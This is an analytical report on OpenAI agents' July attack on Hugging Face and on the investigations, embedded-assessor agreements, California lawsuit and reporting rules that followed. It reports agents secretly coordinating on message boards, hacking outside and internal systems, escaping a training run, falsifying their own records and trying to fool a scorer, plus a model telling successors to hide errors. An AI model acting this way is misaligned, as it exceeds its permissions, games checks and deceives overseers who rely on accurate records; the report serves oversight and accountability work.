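The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol was a weakness because the model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators did not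 catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

They thought a competent human with enough time would have made few of these mistakes, but also said that people could not have analysed so much material in the time available. More time would have allowed more checking by hand, so the weakness of the analysis was connected to the short visits.

### Records from outside the agreed dates

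The end date created a problem for earlier evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a week after the agreed period ended. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. The agents might therefore have deleted or edited earlier messages before OpenAI copied them.

Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, so they could not check whether the agents had deleted or edited messages. They considered it unlikely because, in the transcripts they did have, agents sometimes tried to do this but never succeeded, and seemed to have little reason to. This reasoning is sensible, but it uses the agents' behaviour from before they were able to alter messages to predict what they did later.

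At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign that any agent had altered earlier entries by 13 July, although many had wanted to. But the investigators could not rule out that agents had done so later, when they had greater access.

A successful alteration might also leave no trace. The investigators argued that agents would probably have passed through a stage between crude tests and perfect concealment, and said they would have expected to see examples of it. That makes large-scale tampering improbable. Transcripts from the following week could have provided a more direct check.

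The end date was therefore better suited to examining the attack than to examining what happened to the evidence afterwards. Hugging Face was no longer under attack after 13 July, but records of the attack remained in systems the agents could reach. Similarly, air accident investigators would want to know who had handled a flight recorder between the crash and the laboratory.

Starting the account in July also makes the answer on collaboration harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that agents had used an earlier message board during training in May, when the research model behind the July attack was in training. It also says that training sometimes rewarded improvised communication of this kind. Without this history, the transcripts suggest that agents found the later board by chance, because they often reacted to it with great excitement.

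Both accounts can be true, because an agent with no memory of earlier runs may still have acquired a habit from training. If the agents found each other by accident, closing the channel they used might be enough to prevent a recurrence, but if training had taught them to look for such channels, they are likely to find another. The investigators could tell from their records how the agents collaborated during one week in July, but not which explanation was right.

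### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the investigators' report is 91. OpenAI's report has a wider scope, although it is shorter.

| | Outside investigation | OpenAI's report |
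|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July on | 8 May to the response after 19 July |
| Agents' behaviour and reasoning | Detailed, with excerpts | Mostly summarised |
| Causes in training | Excluded | Covered |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Excluded after 13 July | Covered |
| Safeguards and remedies | Excluded | Covered |
| Who checked it | The investigators, within the agreed scope | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike and other advisers |

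Although the outside investigation had a narrow scope, OpenAI itself disclosed some information on these subjects, and some of it was embarrassing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

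On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand why the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.

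OpenAI also admitted that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. It found that complex cheating and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. These findings are more credible because they go against OpenAI's interest. But they come from OpenAI's search of its own training records, and the outside investigators could not repeat the search.

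The claims that favour OpenAI need an outside check more than the others do. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The system had not been running on these tests. OpenAI also says that, for its review, it used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the result depends on those improvements, it shows that OpenAI can now recognise an incident it has already studied, which is easier than recognising a new one.

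OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its key findings. But OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's outside lawyers. Work done for lawyers can be legally privileged, as Cruise's review was, and readers have only OpenAI's account of the validation. Confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigators.

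The investigators also had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had read several drafts of theirs. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate records had affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be accurate if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, but the investigators had no chance to ask OpenAI about this before they published.

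The reports also differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had learned how to produce the required answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's accompanying post is closer to this view than its technical report is.

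This is the strongest argument for the outside investigation, despite its narrow scope. Hiding the answers better would have been an obvious remedy if the agents had only wanted answers, but it would have done much less to stop agents that already had them and were trying to make cheating look legitimate.

Neither report fully examines the people who received the early warnings. OpenAI said its report covered the technical lessons and that it was still reviewing, separately, how it responds to such incidents. It remains unclear why the warning from late May did not reach the leaders dealing with the problem in July, or what the staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew about the earlier activity. Similar questions about who had known of a fault and why managers had carried on were central to explaining both of NASA's shuttle accidents.

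Forlini noted that the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents was also omitted, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. The outside investigators, whose agreed questions included the prompts, reported that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness and warned them that any other approach would fail. That is probably the most important point, but readers cannot judge the wording from a description.

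### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' one protection against misuse of this right was a statement at the top of their report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. They could have changed that statement if OpenAI had insisted on removing something important without an agreed description.

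This would have warned readers that something was missing, but not what. The protection also depends on the investigators' judgement of what is important and their willingness to embarrass OpenAI by saying so.

The investigators disclosed some of the redactions. Their private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model, some figures, and part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts. It cited intellectual property as the reason.

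That reason is plausible for training details. Developers also guard raw reasoning, because competitors can use it to train their own models. Redacting the estimation method is a bigger problem for readers, because they cannot check one of the calculations that support the claim that the transcripts were nearly complete. The investigators had reached a similar result by tracing random messages, so their conclusion does not depend on the redacted method alone.

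OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality. After its feedback, the investigators made corrections to the METR and Redwood report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They describe this feedback only in general terms, so readers can't reconstruct the specific changes. After the Amsterdam crash, the Dutch Safety Board printed the comments on its draft, which allowed a newspaper to reconstruct what the Board had changed.

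In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware during the investigation that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

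Besides METR's own access, the investigators were concerned that a harsh report could convince another developer that it was safer to investigate alone, since no law had forced OpenAI to admit them. The public might then learn less about the next incident. But this argument has no obvious limit, because almost any criticism could discourage a company from inviting its critics. An investigator who accepts it has to decide how much candour to give up for future access, and readers cannot tell what these investigators decided.

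The effect was probably greater on wording than on facts. The published report states that hundreds of agents joined the attack, that OpenAI's agents falsified records and that important questions were out of scope. A company trying to suppress the worst findings would have removed these first. But a change of emphasis can matter even if the facts remain, as with the Amsterdam report.

The Swedish investigators whom Lundberg and colleagues interviewed also adapted their work to what its recipients would accept. METR and Redwood were unusual in admitting something similar in their own report. Their honesty is a good reason to trust them, but it does not remove the pressure. A permanent accident board faces less of this pressure because it does not need a company's invitation. Standing access, which OpenAI later promised to embedded assessors, could also help if the company cannot easily withdraw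 it.

The investigators nevertheless thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called their work an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood the next day, Greenblatt (2026) criticises the terms of the investigation only indirectly, by listing what they excluded: the behaviour before and after the attack, the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's investigation and remedies. He also repeats that he and his colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report and could not confirm its claims.

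There is a good case for their view. OpenAI let outside investigators in eight days after it disclosed its part in the attack, while its own investigation was still going on. It gave them unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and twice extended their access when they found gaps. Cruise's lawyers had seen far more of Cruise's internal messages, but the company was paying them.

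However, OpenAI chose to grant the extensions, which were not part of the original plan. Without the third visit, the investigators would probably have missed the falsified records. Another developer could cite this precedent, offer the terms of 29 July and end the investigation after two days.

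## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the access they were promised

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside researchers the kind of access that employees have. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups, one of which said its access was not comparable to an employee's. The new assessors can examine how OpenAI trains its models, a subject the Hugging Face investigation had to leave out. But OpenAI decides which models, records and staff they see, and by December one group had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the group's assessment.

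### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for AI companies to control the pace of development. As a first step, he proposed bringing in embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside an AI developer and examine its models or safeguards. Anthropic pledged to admit them, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic pledged "employee-level access". Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, summarized the companies' commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as employee-like access to "their training, evaluation, and deployment".

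These phrases don't specify which employee the companies had in mind. A researcher at OpenAI presumably can't read everything its lawyers write. In October, METR suggested a more useful standard, that outside experimenters should ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". That would include the code used in training and the company's simulation tools.

Outside groups used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger the model poses also depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

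METR and Redwood had already tried a limited version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, partly during the Hugging Face investigation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

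The exercise is good evidence that inside access can reveal faults a company has missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in late September included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that training rewards deception, which outsiders could not exploit in the same way.

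### The four agreements

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the work also supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. It offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This was already less than employee-like access.

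| Assessor | Question | Access to models and data |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
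| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they miss? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What do the internal workings of models reveal about unwanted behaviour during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. A single run can produce many saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. An assessor can compare checkpoints to see roughly when a behaviour appeared.

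Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an investigation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Working mainly for OpenAI's researchers puts Goodfire in a weaker position to judge OpenAI in public, though its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

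Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's terms in more detail and are the main sources for this comparison. Some of Apollo's terms come from thezvi and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment intended in early 2027 |
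| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI must approve |
| Access to OpenAI's staff | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers who can provide context |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
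| Disclosure of limits | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has some authority over the company, will also receive the unredacted findings, including material withheld from readers.

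Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the ban on publishing results about such models seriously limits what the public can learn. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on an internal model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed dangerous behaviour in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI may fear that the results would reveal its unreleased technology to competitors, but this would not justify withholding a general statement that a test had failed.

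### What Apollo can publish

Apollo's task is to find out whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe, a behaviour it calls subversion. OpenAI had already published an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising later versions to hide errors from users.

OpenAI divided the work into four claims, which Apollo will assess in two stages:

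1. Training did not give models an incentive to engage in subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will write one report on training and another on the remaining claims. It will include the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI is allowed to withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, even if it is evidence for their conclusions. OpenAI is not allowed to do either merely because the information makes the company look bad. This rule is useful, but nearly every unpublished detail about training an AI model is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to withhold or remove damaging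 information.

Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions therefore matters more. If OpenAI removes the only good evidence for a finding, Apollo can say that readers can no longer judge the finding for themselves. METR and Redwood had no comparable right in the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

Apollo can publish information based on its assessors' conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

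Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that OpenAI ran a model without its usual monitoring for a weekend, and that the model left notes telling its successor to hide mistakes. How much readers learn depends on what happens next:

- **The engineer is not on the approved list.** Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. The engineer may then decide to say nothing, in which case neither Apollo nor its readers learn of the weekend.
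- **The engineer is on the list, and OpenAI confirms the story.** Apollo can publish it, subject to the rules on redaction.
- **OpenAI refuses, but Apollo finds the notes in a transcript and the gap in the monitoring records.** Apollo can publish the finding. If OpenAI has the notes redacted as confidential, readers get the conclusion with less of the evidence.
- **OpenAI refuses, and Apollo finds no proof.** Apollo can report the refusal and explain that it could not reach a firm conclusion about monitoring. Readers don't learn what the engineer said about the notes.

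The third outcome is possible only if the agreed scope covers both the model and the weekend. Otherwise, Apollo has no right to the records that would prove the engineer's account, and that account is not enough on its own.

Confirmation is worth seeking because the engineer could be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a careful investigator would look for other evidence anyway. But an independent accident board judges for itself whether a witness is credible, and it can report that a company disputes what the witness said. Apollo's agreement lets the investigated company keep an unproven statement out of the report altogether. The refusal would be visible, which may discourage OpenAI from refusing often, though a sentence noting the refusal would probably do it less harm than the engineer's story.

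### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to the Arabic-language news site El Badil, a member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the part was the complete training run of a frontier model.

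Both descriptions could be accurate, because a complete reinforcement learning run is a large amount of material but can still be only one part of how a company trains a model. Studying the newest model closely may also be more useful than looking briefly at several. But OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone. A single training run also cannot settle the third claim, about what models have done in internal use.

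EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale, another AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive conclusion with this access. Nightingale made this prediction when the work had barely started. The accounts of the dispute are also weaker evidence than the published terms, because they come from small news sites relaying social media posts.

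The dispute suggests that the disclosure terms have some value. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and the public learned of the narrower scope while there was still time to change it. In the Hugging Face investigation, readers learned the terms only when the report came out.

### METR's proposal and the agreed scope

METR's October proposal for an alignment assessment had a much wider aim than its agreement with OpenAI. It described a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example.

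OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one reinforcement learning run, its largest so far, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also noted that METR would work within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" that OpenAI had not defined. In November, OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of its monitoring, because the two sides had yet to settle the scope.

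Even the narrow assessment lets METR examine training, which it could not do in July. It can set its own priorities within the training run, search the transcripts, query different checkpoints and design experiments to provoke bad behaviour. If a model learned to cheat or to communicate secretly during this run, METR has a reasonable chance of seeing when that began.

The largest run is a sensible place to start, but an assessor with access only to that run will not learn whether the same thing happened in others. OpenAI says several runs contributed to the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who saw only the last of them might have found agents already looking for message boards and had no way to discover where the habit came from.

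As thezvi points out, none of the four groups is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their questions cover models, tests and safeguards, but not what managers did with warnings. The assessors may therefore never explain why a warning from May 2026 failed to reach the people dealing with the agents in July.

### Messages, interviews and OpenAI's replies

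Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

Staff chats supplied the most damaging evidence in the Cruise review. Company messages also contain personal and commercial information that has nothing to do with AI safety, which is a fair reason not to open all of them to assessors. But OpenAI's concern about privacy would not prevent it from allowing searches of the channels about a particular training run or incident.

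The approved lists have a similar weakness. They may quickly direct assessors to the people who know the most, but the most useful witness is sometimes someone nobody thought to invite, such as Thiokol's Allan McDonald in the Challenger inquiry. Under Apollo's rules, if an employee like him approached a researcher, the researcher would have to involve the company first.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if all this is true, an assessor who has to ask for an interview has less freedom than an employee who can approach colleagues directly.

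OpenAI also said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments. There may well be no accepted rules for this new kind of work, but guidance was available. Apollo and METR had both published proposals before November, and Transluce is using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to document its working conditions. More importantly, the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. His pledge was itself a standard, and Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to it.

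Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict assessors. CNA reported that AI companies worry assessors could take their methods to rivals. This supports rules on conflicts of interest, secure devices and a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor, all of which OpenAI's protocols cover. Screening assessors for such risks, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, also seems reasonable. Choosing which employees may speak to a screened assessor does much less to protect secrets and gives the company more influence over the findings.

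Mother Jones argued that an investigation could not be truly independent if OpenAI had the final say over much of it and set different terms for each group. Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the terms support part of its complaint. The groups need different records because they are studying different questions, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI has explicitly promised Apollo not to redact a finding merely for being unfavourable, while Transluce's published terms contain no such promise.

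### The dismissed researchers

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi, and the stated reason for their dismissal was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Their involvement alone does not prove that METR received the information, or that OpenAI dismissed them for helping METR's investigators.

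The three saw the new arrangements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the arrangements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at the company, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

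The three researchers had just lost their jobs, which gave them a reason to criticise OpenAI, but the published terms confirm much of what they said about access. The terms do not explain the dismissals. OpenAI may have been punishing a serious breach of confidentiality, or it may have treated information that investigators needed as a leak. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what the researchers shared. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but warns that they could discourage other staff from talking. Employees on Apollo's approved list know that OpenAI selected the names, and may also know that three colleagues who worked with the last outside investigators were dismissed.

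### Anthropic's programme

It is unclear whether Anthropic, which made its pledge first, has begun its own programme. On 18 November NPR wrote only that the company had said it would set one up. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei later published a second essay describing steps Anthropic had taken on its own. By early December 2026 there was no sign of published terms to compare with those of Apollo or Transluce.

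In the meantime, the outside evaluator METR published an assessment on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment raised concern about how close AI companies were to having AI build more powerful models by itself, and NPR cited it as an example of what outside evaluators had already contributed. Anthropic has therefore allowed outside scrutiny of at least one important question, but that doesn't establish that any outsider has had the same access as an employee. OpenAI has drawn more criticism partly because two of its assessors published their terms in enough detail for others to compare them with the pledge.

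## Legal powers to investigate AI developers

METR, Redwood and the embedded assessors could examine OpenAI only on terms the company had accepted. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, while the public knew of 27 cases. A state can demand records that a company would not volunteer, but it sues to establish whether the company broke the law, which is a different question from why its agents misbehaved. Neither California's AI safety law nor the European Union's required an outside investigation of the July attack.

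### More than 80 losses of control

Rob Bonta, California's elected attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). About seven weeks later, he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in a San Francisco court.

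The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public by the time of the suit. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents.

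The larger figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported to the state, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and nobody has confirmed each one separately. It does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. An agent that opened a forbidden web page might count as a loss of control without harming anyone. Bonta blurred the distinction between a loss of control and a successful attack when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

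The complaint alleges that agents reached the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites without permission. It also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in at Hugging Face is less reassuring, because an early alarm helps only if the agents are then stopped.

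OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for disclosing fewer incidents to the public than to the state. It was still searching its old records, and some cases may have needed checking. It had also started to publish more incidents, including those in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By that standard, OpenAI could not leave out an incident merely because it seemed minor.

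These allegations remain untested. The state makes them "on information and belief", meaning it believes them to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge. The state also wrote the complaint to persuade a judge, so it had no reason to include the most favorable explanation for what the defendant did.

### The answer to the subpoena

California says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta's office told reporters it could not determine the size of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*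 (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

Seven weeks is a short time to answer a broad demand for documents. Cruise's lawyers took three months to collect and review its records, with the company's full cooperation. Some of OpenAI's files may also be privileged, because its outside lawyers were involved in the investigation. These are reasonable grounds for delaying the release of internal messages, but they are less convincing for a list of incidents, since OpenAI must have had some kind of list to arrive at the figure of more than 80.

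OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. The statement does not dispute the figure of 80 or explain the response to the subpoena.

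The independent report, presumably the one by METR and Redwood, supports OpenAI's claim that it was open about the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI can't use it to answer California's complaint about other incidents, because the agreement of 29 July excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. A company can cite an outside report as evidence of its openness, and few people will check what the investigators were not allowed to examine.

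Pusateri also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly true, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's alleged refusal to describe known incidents would also be a reason to sue it in particular.

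California has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn a state budget deficit into a projected surplus. The state's financial interest did not prevent the lawsuit, but it could affect the terms of any settlement.

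### What the lawsuit will examine

California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community, and argues that the danger outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

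These claims determine which facts the state's lawyers need. Suppose OpenAI's files show that a training run rewarded agents for setting up hidden message boards, and that nobody at the company noticed. This might be the most useful discovery for engineers elsewhere, because their own training could be doing the same. California's lawyers would need it only if it helped show that OpenAI had ignored a danger or deceived the public. An old blog post that promised constant oversight might help them more, though engineers would learn nothing about the agents from it.

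The parties to a lawsuit can nevertheless obtain evidence that invited researchers cannot. Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can enforce those demands. OpenAI could not limit the state to a list of approved employees, as it does with Apollo. However, judges often allow companies to keep commercial documents confidential during a case, and if the two sides settle, the public may never see most of the evidence.

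The suit also gives OpenAI a reason to tell other investigators less. If an assessor reported that OpenAI's monitoring had failed, California could use the finding, so the company's lawyers may want to read every draft with the trial in mind. Congress reduced this problem in aviation by barring the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the factual records. The embedded assessors have no comparable protection.

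The state wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI return money and give up any profits it gained unlawfully. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than Cruise paid for one false report. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines, and to write a good one the court would need to know which changes would work.

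### What the rules required after the July attack

California already had a law for incidents at AI developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. As enacted, it lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
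- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured no one, and the known damage was far below that sum. State officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

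The officials' answer is easy to understand for the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, but the rule on deception is more open to argument. OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their own records during a test of their hacking skills that was not designed to provoke deception. The developer is the first to judge whether this also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, when it decides whether to report. California learned of the 80 cases while investigating OpenAI, and it is suing under laws on business practices and nuisance that long predate AI agents.

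The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, and OpenAI notified them about the attack. But GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate a model, with help from independent experts if it wishes, but no rule requires it to do so after an incident. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start using these powers in August 2026, just after the attack.

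| Rule | Status at the time of the attack | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force, but officials said that the incident did not reach the reporting threshold | None required |
| EU AI Act | In force; OpenAI notified the authorities | Possible, but not required |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Not yet in effect; audits begin in 2028 | Audits of developers |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, after the attack | An outside auditor, on a voluntary basis |

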